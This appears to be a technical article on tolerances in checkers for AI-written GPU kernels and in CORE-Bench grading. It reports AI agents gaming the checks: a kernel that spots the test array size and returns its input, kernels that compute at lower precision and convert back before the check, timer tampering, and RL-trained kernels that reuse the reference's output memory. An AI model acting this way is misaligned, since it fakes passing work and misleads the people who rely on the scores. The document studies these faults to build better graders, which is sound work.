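A benchmark can find more faults by using more extreme inputs, but Du and colleagues show that this works only up to a point. In a sum over 4,096 terms, mixed-sign inputs scaled up by a factor of more than about 300 made a correct fp32 kernel fail, because the terms nearly cancelled and left a large relative error. Much larger inputs are safe if they all have the same sign, because the sum grows with them and the error allowed by the relative tolerance grows with the sum.

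This limit matters for fuzzing, which tests a program on many varied random inputs. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) reports that fuzzing caught all nine faulty kernels in a set of 24 and passed all 15 correct ones. The original program was not public, so Du and colleagues rebuilt the method from its description and tried it on 235 problems. Their version detected 86.2% of the confirmed faults but rejected correct kernels 107 times. The original may behave better.

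Two of the whole-network problems exceed the limit even with KernelBench's own inputs. Du and colleagues compared the official references' outputs in fp32 and fp64. In one problem, based on the Mamba-2 architecture, outputs reached 10²⁰, and the two versions differed by more than the tolerance at 352 positions. In the other, an image-processing network, 9,379 positions differed by more than the tolerance, with a maximum difference of 0.74. A correct fp32 kernel can therefore fail these problems, and the researchers regard scores on them as noise. The current fp32 tolerance is tighter than the 0.01 they used, so it could affect more problems.

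### Lower precision as a shortcut

A kernel can often run faster in fp16 than in fp32 because each number takes half the memory. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) built *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark of 235 kernel problems, at the chipmaker Nvidia. Their AI agents repeatedly rewrote kernels to make them faster. In 259 submissions (6.4% of the total), the kernel calculated at lower precision than the problem required and converted the result back before the check.

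Using lower precision was the most common way of gaming the benchmark. In total, the researchers rejected 589 submissions (14.5%), including 134 that tampered with the timing functions and 100 that hid work from the timer. In the mutation analysis, a tolerance of 0.01 missed 92% of the faults that stored results in fp16, which may explain why lower precision is tempting.

Lin and colleagues responded with tighter tolerances, calibrated on repeated runs of the reference. Their checker also rejects an all-zero output unless the reference is trivial. Because some problems don't need 32 bits, they still count lower internal precision as an optimisation rather than cheating if the kernel's output meets the tight tolerance.

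KernelBench's newer fp32 tolerance should catch many of these kernels too. For values near 1, it allows an error of 0.0002, while rounding to fp16 can cause an error of almost 0.0005. *The FM Agent* (2025), which describes a system of AI agents for research and engineering problems, had already tightened the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 for its tests on KernelBench.

### Is the tolerance at fault, or the inputs?

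One reply to these findings is that the test inputs are too narrow, and better inputs would expose most wrong kernels without a tighter tolerance. Some of the evidence clearly supports this. KernelBench tests ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, on inputs that contain no negative numbers. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checks for the size of the test array and returns the input unchanged. It scored a 374-fold speedup, and its output was exactly right, so it would have passed even with a tolerance of zero.

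A second kernel used an unstable formula for variance. Its error was below 0.0001 on the standard inputs but rose to 0.236 when the inputs were three times as large.

The researchers therefore built KernelBench-Verified, which tests each kernel on the original inputs and on the same inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. Its fp32 tolerance is 0.001, between KernelBench's old and new values. They tested seven models, and for 35 of the 250 problems, at least one model's kernel passed on the original inputs but failed on a multiplied set.

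Du and colleagues tested KernelBench-Verified on a larger set of 8,215 confirmed faults, including faults in whole networks. It detected 8.5 percentage points more of them than the original check did. Lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.001 accounted for 4.5 points of that gain, and the new inputs accounted for the other 4.0.

But those new inputs only rescale the old ones, and better ones exist. Du and colleagues kept the tolerance at 0.01 and chose the inputs that exposed the most faults in each problem. In the smaller problems, two chosen inputs detected 98.0% of the faults, compared with 83.1% for KernelBench's five random ones. When they chose inputs using half of the faults and tested them on the other half, the inputs still detected 94.8%. This comparison somewhat favours changing the inputs over changing the tolerance, because every counted fault has, by definition, an input that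 exposes it.

In the softmax problem, testing with well-chosen inputs would catch a wrong answer that testing with rescaled inputs misses. Multiplying the inputs by 3 raises the largest correct value only to about 0.000008, so an array of zeros would still pass KernelBench-Verified's tolerance of 0.001. If one number in each row were 20, its correct softmax value would be almost 1, and zeros would fail even at a tolerance of 0.01.

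Some faults would pass under any reasonable tolerance. A kernel by Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 passed all of KernelBench-Verified's tests although it matched the target values to the rows of a table instead of the columns. The final output is a single average over about a billion random numbers, so it is nearly the same either way. By a rough calculation, the difference is about 0.00001, so the kernel would also pass under KernelBench's tolerance of 0.0001. Exposing the fault would require inputs whose rows and columns differ systematically.

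*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) also argues that what a check tests matters more than its threshold. Its verifier looks for behavior that is wrong at any tolerance, such as giving a different answer on each run or returning a finite number where the reference gives NaN. Its verdicts differed from those of a standard loose check 1,487 times in one direction and 14 times in the other, which the paper takes as evidence that the verifier is not merely stricter. That inference is weak, since lowering a tolerance also changes verdicts in only one direction. But the faults do show that a tighter tolerance is not enough.

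Tightening the tolerance may also reject correct kernels. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the fp32 tolerance from 0.001 to KernelBench's current 0.0001, the share of single-operation problems solved fell from 99% to 83% for GPT-5.5 and from 95% to 71% for Claude Opus 4.7, but stayed at 83% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers consider 0.0001 too strict because correct kernels that add long sums in a different order can exceed it. They base this argument on an estimate of rounding error, so some of the rejected kernels may have been faulty.

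The stricter tolerance also distorted the speed results. GPT-5.5's kernels were no faster, but its average speedup on these problems rose from 0.90 to 1.25 because the tolerance mainly removed kernels with long sums, which tended to be slow.

The reply about narrow inputs is largely right for boundary faults and shortcuts like the ReLU kernel, but less convincing for lower precision. An fp16 result that is off by 0.05% will pass a 1% tolerance on most inputs, so a benchmark meant to require full fp32 accuracy needs a tighter limit.

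### When the check becomes a training reward

A loose tolerance can do more damage when developers train a model on the checker's verdicts. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write kernels, using 180 KernelBench problems. An incorrect kernel earned a reward of 0. A correct one earned

0.3 + (PyTorch's running time) / (the kernel's running time)

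A correct kernel that only matches PyTorch's speed therefore earns 1.3. The wrong softmax kernel with the 283-fold speedup would earn 283.3.

Such a reward can also make the model less likely to produce correct kernels. In the simpler of two training methods, Baronio and colleagues generated 16 kernels for each problem. They calculated each kernel's training signal by subtracting the group's mean reward from the kernel's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that 15 correct kernels earn 1.3 each and one wrong kernel earns 283.3. The wrong kernel then gets a signal of about +3.9, which makes it more likely, and each correct kernel gets about −0.26, which makes it less likely.

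Kernels that skip work are faster, so the wrong outputs that pass a loose check tend to earn the highest rewards.

Baronio and colleagues saw their models game the reward, though not through the tolerance. Some kernels called the PyTorch code they were meant to replace. A bug also let kernels reuse the memory that held the reference's output, so a kernel that calculated only part of the answer could pass. The researchers note that when a model cannot yet write correct kernels, cheating kernels may be the only ones that earn a positive reward, so training strongly reinforces them. They gave zero reward to kernels that used forbidden PyTorch functions, and ran each kernel before the reference instead of after it.

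None of these studies trained a model with a loose tolerance and measured whether it learned to exploit it, but the indirect evidence is worrying. Both wrong softmax kernels came from models that Agarwal and colleagues had not trained on the benchmark's score, so the behaviour can already be present before such training begins. Lin and colleagues' agents also often used lower precision when they were only searching for faster kernels.

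Better test inputs are less reliable in training than in a single evaluation. KernelBench-Verified always applies the same four transformations, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a model could anticipate them. A model told which hidden test it failed could also adjust its kernel to pass that test without fixing the fault.

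## How can a tolerance be derived from the arithmetic?

KernelBench and its revisions apply one tolerance to every problem in a given number format, although a sum of a million numbers accumulates more rounding error than a sum of ten. Mathematicians have worked out how large this error can be, so a grader's author can calculate a tolerance for each problem instead of choosing a round number.

### The error of a sum

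Rounding a result to the nearest number in its format changes it by at most a fraction u, called the unit roundoff. Adding n numbers one after another takes n − 1 additions, each with an error of up to u times the running total. The running total cannot exceed the sum of the numbers' absolute values, so the whole error is at most about

n·u·(|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)

In fp32, u is 2⁻²⁴. For 4,096 terms, n·u is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, so a sum of positive numbers is accurate to 0.024% or better.

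An error that large would require every rounding error to be as big as possible and in the same direction. In practice some results round up and others down, so the errors partly cancel. The typical error is closer to √n·u times the sum of absolute values, which is about 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ in this example, 64 times smaller than the worst case.

| Format | u | n·u for 4,096 terms | √n·u for 4,096 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
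| fp64 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| fp32 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| fp16 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 | 0.03 |
| bf16 | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 16 | 0.25 |

In the two 16-bit formats, the worst-case limit is larger than the sum, so it guarantees nothing. Many kernels avoid the problem by keeping the running total in fp32 even when their inputs and outputs are in bf16.

The √n rule was only a rule of thumb until Higham and Mary (2019) proved a version of it in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*. If rounding errors are independent and average zero, the error in a sum stays within about λ·√n·u times the sum of the terms' absolute values, with a probability of at least 1 − 2n·exp(−λ²/2). For 4,096 terms, λ = 6 gives a probability of about 99.99% and a limit of 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ in fp32, a tenth of the worst case. Even this limit is generous, since λ = 1 was enough in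 all but one of 5,000 fp32 tests on random numbers between 0 and 1. Hallman (2021) calculates how long a sum can be before such limits stop being useful in *A Refined Probabilistic Error Bound for Sums*. With a cautious λ of 9, the maximum is about 3.5 trillion terms in fp32 but only 810 in bf16.

The √n rule can fail because rounding errors are not really random. Higham and Mary describe a very long sum of positive numbers in which the running total becomes so large that adding another term no longer changes it, and every such error goes in the same direction. Their fp32 errors grew beyond what the rule predicts after about a million terms. *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products* (2019) also reports that the rule fails for long lists of non-negative numbers.

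The second case is repeated data, where the same rounding error recurs. In Shi's example, a program multiplies 4,096 ones by 1 + 3/512 and adds the results. The nearest bf16 number to the multiplier is 1 + 4/512, so every product is 1/512 too large and the total is too large by 8. A limit that treated the errors as independent would allow an error of only 1.42 and would reject this correct calculation every time.

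Worst-case limits avoid that mistake but are often far too loose. In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) describe a system for checking that an outside company ran the neural network a customer paid for. They calculated worst-case limits for individual operations and compared them with the differences they measured between four types of GPU. For transformers, the architecture behind most language models, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller. That gap leaves room for a dishonest company to cheat. Attacks that kept every error within the worst-case limits succeeded in up to 2.4% of attempts on an 8-billion-parameter language model. None succeeded against limits based on the measured differences, which also rejected no honest results.

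### Why cancellation makes relative error unbounded

The limits above are proportional to the sum of the absolute values, not to the result. Dividing by the result gives the relative error:

relative error ≤ n·u·(|x₁| + … + |xₙ|) / |x₁ + … + xₙ|

The fraction after n·u is 1 if all the terms have the same sign, but it can be arbitrarily large if positive and negative terms nearly cancel.

Suppose that 4,096 fp32 terms have an average magnitude of 1. The √n rule allows an error of about 0.016. If every term is positive, the total is 4,096 and that error is negligible. If the terms cancel to leave 0.01, the allowed error is larger than the total. The real error is usually smaller when the signs are mixed at random, because the running total stays small and each rounding error is proportional to it. Hallman notes that the rule overestimates the error by a factor of about √n for such data. The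 error here would then be about 0.00024, which is 2.4% of a total of 0.01 and 24% of a total of 0.001. The program is correct in each case. Du and colleagues saw the same effect when large inputs of mixed sign made a correct kernel fail.

The remedy is to calculate the absolute tolerance from the terms. For a kernel that adds 4,096 numbers in fp32 and stores the result in bf16, a suitable rule with λ = 6 is

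|a − b| ≤ 2.3 × 10⁻⁵·(|x₁| + … + |xₙ|) + 0.0039·|b|

This has the same form as NumPy's formula. The relative part covers the final rounding to bf16, and the absolute part covers error from the sum. But the absolute part now differs for each output element, and the checker needs the inputs to calculate it.

### What to use as the reference

The rule also assumes that b is the exact answer. An fp64 calculation is close enough for most purposes, since its worst-case error for 4,096 terms is about two billionths of the fp32 error. Many tests instead set b to PyTorch's result in the kernel's output format. If that format is bf16, PyTorch may round after every step, while a kernel that combines the steps can keep intermediate results in fp32 and round once. The kernel is then more accurate than the reference, as in the earlier example where a bf16 reference was 24% too high.

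Shi found that a check using PyTorch's default tolerances and same-format references rejected all 480 runs of two correct kernels from vLLM, a program for running language models. AMD's proposed formula accounts for the format and the length of the sum, but it still rejected 465 of the 480 runs, probably because it used the same references.

AWS Neuron's guidelines recommend an fp32 reference over a bf16 one for this reason. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* uses an fp64 reference and rounds its result to the kernel's format before comparing.

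A high-precision reference doesn't suit every test. One change to the Liger-Kernel library deliberately made a kernel less accurate so that it would round an intermediate result in the same place as Hugging Face's widely used version of the model. Comparing the kernel with an fp64 reference can't show whether that change succeeded, because the kernel is accurate enough to pass with or without it.

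### Calibrating tolerances on correct kernels

Instead of analysing the arithmetic, one can measure the errors of correct kernels. Sarkar (2026), in *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, did this with 8,076 test results from 26 kernels, 16 correct and 10 with planted faults, in fp32 and fp16. For each operation and format, Sarkar recorded the largest absolute error in each passing run of the correct kernel, then took the 95th percentile of those errors and multiplied it by 1.5 for safety to get the new tolerance.

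The calibrated tolerances were far tighter than the hand-picked ones.

| Operation and format | Hand-picked atol | Calibrated atol | Times tighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, fp16 | 0.05 | 0.000023 | 2,184 |
| Softmax, fp16 | 0.02 | 0.000023 | 874 |
| Matrix product, fp32 | 0.05 | 0.00092 | 55 |
| Layer normalisation, fp32 | 0.0001 | 0.000014 | 7 |

Seven of the faulty kernels had a correct counterpart to calibrate on. Of their 2,467 runs, the number detected rose from 1,805 (73.2%) to 2,034 (82.4%). False rejections rose from 0 to 20 of 1,882 runs of correct kernels (1.1%).

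That gain is modest given that the tolerances were often a hundred times tighter, and much of it came from softmax. A GPU processes a row in blocks, and the faulty kernel filled the unused end of the last block with zeros instead of −∞. Since e⁰ is 1, the padding counted towards the row's total. Calibration raised detection of one such fp16 kernel from 28% to 66% of runs, but left its fp32 version at 61%. The fault has no effect on rows that fill their blocks exactly, so no tolerance can detect it there. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, a companion study, found that the kernel failed on 6 of 10 inputs with awkward row lengths and on none of 10 with regular ones. By contrast, leaving out a factor of 0.5 changes the output for almost every input, so a tight enough tolerance will usually detect it.

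The false-rejection rate of 1.1% is probably too low, because Sarkar graded the same runs that had set the tolerances. When Shi applied the method to other libraries, calibrating on earlier runs and grading later ones, the method rejected 31% to 41% of correct runs, depending on the library. Shi used PyTorch's low-precision results as the reference in these comparisons, while Sarkar used fp64. But Shi also tried variants of the method, some with an fp64 reference, and they still rejected 23% to 54% of correct runs.

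### A separate limit for every output

A tolerance calibrated on one set of inputs transfers poorly to others because the error of a correct kernel depends on its input. Shi measured this for the backward pass of RMSNorm, an operation that divides each row by the square root of its mean square plus a small constant, ε. On ordinary random inputs, every correct version passed with atol and rtol both set to 0.00625. On rows whose mean square was close to ε, the division amplified rounding errors, and correct versions needed 20 times that tolerance, 0.125, to pass. A tolerance of 0.125 would miss many faults on ordinary inputs.

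Shi therefore proposes a program called numoracle, which calculates a separate limit for each element of each output. The test's author first writes the operation as a short reference program, stating which intermediate results the kernel rounds and to which format. The order of addition is left open. The tool runs this program in fp64 and keeps an error limit alongside every number:

- Each rounding adds an error of up to u times the number's size.
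- In a sum, the tool adds errors with a common cause directly. It combines unrelated errors as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives the √n rule.
- A function such as the exponential multiplies the error by its slope. The tool adds an allowance for the curve's bend and for the inaccuracy of the GPU's own version of the function.

The first half of the rule for sums prevents the false rejection in the example with 4,096 ones. With the final limits, a correct kernel has at most a one-in-a-million chance of failing per call, if the assumptions hold.

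A second check tests whether correct rounding could have produced the stored number. For example, an exact result of 1.990 lies between the bf16 numbers 1.9844 and 1.9922. A correct kernel stores 1.9922, the nearer one, while a faulty kernel that cuts off the extra digits stores 1.9844. A tolerance of u times the value, here 0.0078, accepts both, but numoracle rejects 1.9844 because no number very close to 1.990 rounds to it.

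In the main tests, numoracle accepted all 33,960 runs of correct kernels and harmless variants on each of two types of GPU. It caught 116 of 124 planted faults, compared with 59 for PyTorch's defaults and 83 for AMD's formula, the best of four fixed rules. It also caught six of seven real bugs from the history of two libraries, missing only the Liger-Kernel change that matched Hugging Face's rounding. It detected a memory error in a vLLM kernel in all 120 runs. vLLM's original test for that kernel had mostly used an atol and rtol of 0.5.

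Fixed tolerances did better when Shi tuned them with full knowledge of the test inputs and faults. They caught 52 of the 53 faults in Liger-Kernel without rejecting any correct run, while numoracle caught 50. But the same tolerances rejected 70% of correct runs on the difficult rows. Carefully tuned tolerances may therefore be enough for a benchmark that always uses the same inputs, while one that varies its inputs would benefit more from limits calculated for each case.

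The method takes more work than choosing two numbers. A mistake in the stated roundings can cause false rejections, as happened once during development, and the tool must first measure the accuracy of each new type of GPU. The tool also gave no verdict on 634 runs of correct kernels with extreme inputs, because it could not rule out a result too large for the format. The organisers of a benchmark of generated kernels would have to decide which roundings to allow, including whether a kernel may use fp16 internally; under a loose tolerance, the kernel's author makes that choice.

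Some faults go undetected even with an ideal tolerance. Putting ε in the wrong place in a normalisation changes an ordinary output by about one part in a million, far less than the error from rounding to bf16. On the main inputs, numoracle missed all three faults of this type, but it caught them all on the difficult rows.

### Checks that need no tolerance

Some requirements are all-or-nothing. A checker can put NaNs and infinities into the input and compare where they appear in the output. It can also run a kernel several times on the same input and compare the results bit for bit, or check that a second call doesn't overwrite the result of the first.

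*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* combined such checks with others whose tolerances are based on the √n rule. The August 2026 study applied them to 2,638 generated kernels that another system had already accepted and timed. Of these, 62.1% failed at least one check, and 39.5% (1,043 kernels) failed in a way that did not depend on a tolerance.

| Failure that needs no tolerance | Kernels |
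|---|---|
| NaN or infinity in the wrong place, or missing | 868 |
| Different output on repeated runs | 126 |
| Failed to run | 62 |
| Output memory shared between calls | 25 |
| GPU error during the checks | 16 |

Some kernels appear in more than one row. One matrix-product kernel returned the same memory on every call, which also explained its fourfold speedup.

Without the check in the first row, the 39.5% falls to 8.7%. Kernels can easily fail that check. CUDA's standard maximum function, for example, returns the other number when one of its inputs is NaN, so a program that replaces negative numbers with zero by taking max(x, 0) also turns NaN into 0. The study argues that this is a real fault in a drop-in replacement, because developers can tell from a NaN that training has gone wrong. That is convincing for a kernel used in training, but it is less clear that a kernel's author did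 anything wrong when writing for a benchmark that was never described as testing invalid inputs.

Whether to require bitwise repeatability is also a policy choice. A kernel that adds partial results in whatever order they finish can be accurate on every run and still fail a test for it. The study excluded one check from its 39.5% figure on similar grounds, because many production kernels deliberately replace extremely small numbers with zero.

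The researchers also examined 31 disputed kernels by hand, which they drew before applying all their filters. They judged 16 to be plainly broken and 8 to depend on the tolerance. The other 7 were outside the scope of the checks, so some of the verifier's rejections need rechecking.

### Does the size of the threshold matter less?

*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* concludes from these results that the standard check is weak mainly because of what it tests and only secondarily because of its threshold. The paper's data allow a rough test of this view. With a tolerance of 0.01, KernelBench's check accepted 1,487 kernels that the verifier rejected. With the newer fp32 tolerance of 0.0001, it still accepted 1,263, so a tolerance a hundred times tighter removed only 15% of the disputed kernels.

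But 958 of the original 1,487 disputed kernels had failed a check that needs no tolerance, and tightening a threshold is not meant to catch those. The other 529 disputes were about the size of an error or about new inputs. If all 224 of the removed kernels came from this group, the tighter tolerance resolved 42% of those disputes. The true share may be lower, since the study doesn't list which kernels were removed. Only about 16 of the roughly 240 additional kernels that the tighter tolerance rejected had passed the verifier.

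In other studies, the threshold mattered more. Du and colleagues found that tightening the tolerance improved detection slightly more than adding new inputs did, and that most precision faults passed under the looser tolerance. Shi kept the inputs the same and changed only the reference and the limits, which raised detection from at most 83 faults to 116. About two thirds of those planted faults changed how or where a kernel rounds its numbers, so the comparison favours better limits, just as an audit with many NaN tests favours checks that use no limits.

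The verifier study's view therefore holds for kernels that mishandle invalid numbers, unusual array sizes or shared memory, but not for kernels that silently calculate at lower precision. Those kernels produce errors on ordinary inputs, so whether they pass depends on the limit.

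## How can a tolerance be derived from repeated runs?

Rounding theory limits how far apart two correct sums can be, but not how much a model's accuracy can vary with its random seed. For results like that, a grader's author can run the correct procedure several times and set the tolerance from the spread of the results. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) used this approach for a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can reproduce published results from a paper's code and data, but some of its limits turned out to be too strict.

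### The prediction interval

A prediction interval is a range, calculated from past runs, that should contain the next run's result with a stated probability, usually 95%. For n runs with standard deviation s, it is

mean ± t·s·√(1 + 1/n)

The square root combines two sources of error. The next run varies around the true mean with variance σ², and the average of n past runs varies around it with variance σ²/n. The errors are independent, so their variances add up to σ²(1 + 1/n). The factor t comes from Student's t distribution and allows for s being an estimate of σ. For a 95% interval, t is 4.30 with three runs and approaches 1.96 as the number of runs grows.

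Suppose three runs of a correct program score 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82. Their mean is 0.81 and their standard deviation s is 0.01. The interval extends 4.30 × √(4/3) × 0.01 ≈ 0.0497 on each side of the mean, so the checker accepts anything from about 0.76 to 0.86. A faulty program that scores 0.77 would pass, although none of the three correct runs scored below 0.80.

More runs make the interval narrower, but most of the narrowing comes from the first ten. If ten runs had the same mean and standard deviation, the multiplier of s would be 2.37 and the interval would be 0.786 to 0.834. With 30 runs, the multiplier would be 2.08 and the interval would be 0.789 to 0.831.

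The formula assumes that the runs are independent and normally distributed, which three runs are too few to check. Scores near a maximum often aren't normally distributed. For example, accuracies of 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00 give an upper limit of 1.04, but accuracy cannot exceed 1. To avoid assuming a normal distribution, a grader's author can accept any result between the lowest and highest past results. If results vary continuously, the chance that the next run falls in this range is (n − 1)/(n + 1), where n is the number of past runs. This is only 50% for three runs and reaches 95% at 39 runs.

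### Confidence and tolerance intervals

A prediction interval is easy to confuse with two other statistical intervals. A confidence interval for the mean, calculated as mean ± t·s/√n, estimates the procedure's true average. A tolerance interval should contain at least a stated share of all future runs, such as 95%, with a stated confidence. This statistical term is unrelated to the tolerance of a numeric check. The table compares the intervals' multipliers of s, with every confidence level and the share of runs set to 95%.

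| Runs | Confidence interval for the mean | Prediction interval for one new run | Tolerance interval for 95% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.98 | 15.6 | 37.7 |
| 3 | 2.48 | 4.97 | 9.92 |
| 5 | 1.24 | 3.04 | 5.08 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 2.37 | 3.38 |
| 30 | 0.37 | 2.08 | 2.55 |

A confidence interval is the wrong limit for a single new result. Its width shrinks towards zero as the author adds runs, while the results vary as much as before. A checker that used it as a limit would reject about 16% of correct results with three reference runs, 51% with ten and 72% with 30. The tutorial *Tempered Expectations* warns researchers against a similar mistake, eyeballing confidence intervals to judge whether a repeated study agrees with the original, and recommends prediction intervals instead. Siegel and colleagues took their method from *Prediction Interval* (Spence and Stanley, 2016), which derived such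 intervals for repeated studies.

The choice between a prediction interval and a tolerance interval depends on how often the checker will use the same limits. A 95% prediction interval covers 95% of future runs on average, taken over all the sets of reference runs that the author might have obtained. By a rough calculation, about one in five sets of three runs gives an interval that covers less than 95% of future runs. If a benchmark grades hundreds of agents against one such set, they all face the higher rate of false rejections.

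A tolerance interval protects against this, but it is very wide when there are few runs. The *Reliability & Life Testing Handbook, Volume 1* gives a multiplier of 9.916 for three runs, twice that of the prediction interval. In the example above, the checker would have to accept scores from 0.71 to 0.91.

### Noisy runs and identical runs

With only three runs, the width of a prediction interval depends heavily on chance. Suppose a score's true standard deviation is 0.01. One in 20 sets of three runs gives scores so close together that the interval extends no more than 0.011 on each side, and the checker then rejects at least a quarter of correct results. Another one in 20 gives an interval that extends at least 0.086 on each side.

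If the results are noisy, the prediction interval can become too wide to be useful. Siegel and colleagues describe a program that reported a probability of 0.42 on one run and 0.78 on the next. Whatever a third run had produced, the interval would have included every number from 0 to 1, so a checker would have accepted any probability. The researchers left this program out and used only papers whose results varied little.

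The opposite problem arises when every run gives the same result. Then s and the width of the interval are both zero, so the checker requires an exact match. This happens however few runs there are, although a few identical runs don't prove that the result never varies. If all three runs return 0.81 and a correct program on another machine returns 0.8100000000000001, the checker rejects it.

Three identical runs are weak evidence that a program's answer doesn't vary. An answer that a program gives on only 80% of its runs will appear three times in a row about half the time. For one CORE-Bench question, about which line in a plot was highest at a certain point, three runs gave the same answer while the benchmark was being built. Several agents later failed the question without making any visible mistake. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, ran the program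 twice more and found that its answer varied.

Repeated runs also measure only the sources of variation that the author allows to vary. In another task that Nadgir and colleagues examined, the answer depended on the software version. The original runs used Python 3.6, and an agent that used Python 3.12 with newer libraries got a different result. More runs on the original setup would not have revealed this. Software versions matter for CORE-Bench because agents have to install the software themselves at the hardest level.

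A third task involved a bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. The program set its random seed at the start, so a full run always gave the same p-value. An agent that ran only the bootstrap step never set the seed, so it got a different p-value each time. The agent used the right calculation, so whether it should pass depends partly on whether the task requires running the whole program.

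### Several questions at once

A 95% prediction interval rejects 5% of correct results by design. If a task has several questions and the checker requires every answer to be right, the chance of failing a correct agent grows with the number of questions. With ten independent questions, a correct agent passes them all with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so it fails the task about 40% of the time.

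| Questions per task | Correct agents rejected |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 8 | 34% |
| 10 | 40% |

The true figure is lower if the answers tend to rise and fall together, as a model's accuracy and its F1 score (another measure of classification quality) usually do.

One remedy is to divide the 5% among the questions. With ten questions, each gets a 99.5% interval, which keeps the overall chance of rejecting a correct agent at or below 5%. But with three runs, the multiplier of s rises from 4.97 to 16.3, and the interval in the earlier example widens to 0.65–0.97. With 30 runs, the multiplier is only 3.1, so this remedy is practical only if the author can do more runs. Another option is to accept nine right answers out of ten. This reduces the false-rejection rate from 40% to about 9% without widening any interval, but it also passes an agent that got one answer plainly wrong.

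A grader may also compare several later runs of the same program against one set of reference runs. For this case, the textbook chapter *Constructing Statistical Intervals Assuming a Normal Distribution Using Simple Tabulations* gives multipliers for intervals that should contain all of 2, 5, 10 or 20 future results.

### How CORE-Bench rejected correct answers

CORE-Bench contains 90 papers from computer science, medicine and social science. Each paper has one to eight questions about its results, such as a model's test accuracy or the label on a plot's axis, and an agent must answer all of them correctly to pass. To set the tolerance for numeric answers, the researchers ran each paper's code three times by hand and accepted any answer within the 95% prediction interval of those runs.

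Only 17 of the 181 questions had answers that varied between runs, so an agent that reproduced all 90 papers perfectly would lose, on average, less than one question to joint rejection. The other 164 questions had fixed answers, and the interval for the numeric ones had zero width.

This strictness went unnoticed for more than a year because agents rarely reached a correct answer that could be wrongly rejected. When the benchmark came out in September 2024, the best agent solved 21% of the tasks at the hardest level, and many attempts failed while the agent was still installing software.

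In December 2025, the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the 45 test papers using Claude Code, the company's coding tool. The automatic checker scored it at 78%. Carlini noticed that some of the rejected answers looked right, and the benchmark's developers spent three days checking them. They raised the score to 95% in their post *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

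The post attributes the correction to three causes, of which only the first concerns the width of the interval:

- Some answers differed from a fixed reference only by a small floating-point error.
- Some questions were ambiguous, and the agent had chosen a valid interpretation that the developers hadn't expected.
- One task was impossible because its dataset was no longer online.

The developers removed the impossible task and marked eight others as correct. The post doesn't give the number of those eight that failed for numeric reasons, so the whole correction can't be attributed to the zero-width intervals. Before rounding, the score rose from 77.8% to 95.5%, or 17.7 points. Removing the impossible task accounts for about 1.8 of these points, and the numeric errors and ambiguous questions together account for the other 15.9. The scores correspond to 35 of 45 tasks before the correction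 and 42 of 44 after it. The post doesn't explain why the number of correct tasks rose by only seven when eight were marked as correct.

The correction also made scores on the public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, harder to compare, because it shows a manually checked score for this agent only. The next entry, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same tool, scored 62% under automatic grading, which may also have rejected some of its correct answers. The fair comparison is between the automatic scores, 78% and 62%, though both are probably too low.

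Nadgir and colleagues later audited the hardest level more thoroughly, using a language model to search the agents' logs and checking its findings by hand. They found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks.

| Error | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grading | 7 | A text file gives an accuracy unrounded, but the reference is the rounded figure from a plot |
| Unsolvable task | 4 | A dataset is no longer online |
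| Unclear or mistaken question | 3 | The question asks for accuracy on a test set without saying which one |
| Wrong reference | 1 | The question asks for the highest value on an axis, but the reference is the lowest |

A wider tolerance could fix only some of the seven grading errors, because that group also includes tasks with more than one right answer. It would not help with the other eight tasks.

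The audit also found false acceptances. In 20 tasks, an agent could get the answer from an existing file or by a trivial shortcut, without reproducing the result. One question asked for the label of a blue line, which an agent could guess from the order in which a common plotting library assigns colours. These answers were exactly right, so no numeric limit could have rejected them.

### What version 1.1 changed

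Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added 10 to produce CORE-Bench v1.1, which has 39 tasks. They also changed the grading in four ways.

The first widens every prediction interval slightly by accepting answers that match either limit within NumPy's default tolerances. For three runs that all returned 0.81, the checker now allows an error of about 0.000008 instead of zero. This is enough to cover floating-point differences, and it barely changes intervals that were already wide.

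The new allowance is too small to cover rounding. If a plot shows 0.81 and the program's output file says 0.8134, the difference is 0.0034, hundreds of times the allowance. With the second change, the checker therefore accepts an unrounded answer when the reference is a rounded version of it. The third change, which affected one task, lets logical true and false values match the words "True" and "False". The fourth adds alternative answers to some questions. For example, one program draws the same quantity in different colours in two plots, and the checker now accepts either colour for that line.

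Inspect Evals' *CORE-Bench*, a separate implementation of the benchmark, handles rounding differently. Since December 2025, it has rounded the agent's answer to the precision of the reference before comparing them. With a reference of 0.81, this accepts anything between 0.805 and 0.815. The tolerance therefore depends on how many digits the reference is written with. A reference of 0.8 accepts anything between 0.75 and 0.85, which is almost as wide as the prediction interval from the three noisy runs in the earlier example. A program that stores 0.80 as an ordinary number also loses the final zero, so a checker that reads the precision from the stored number would allow ten times the intended error.

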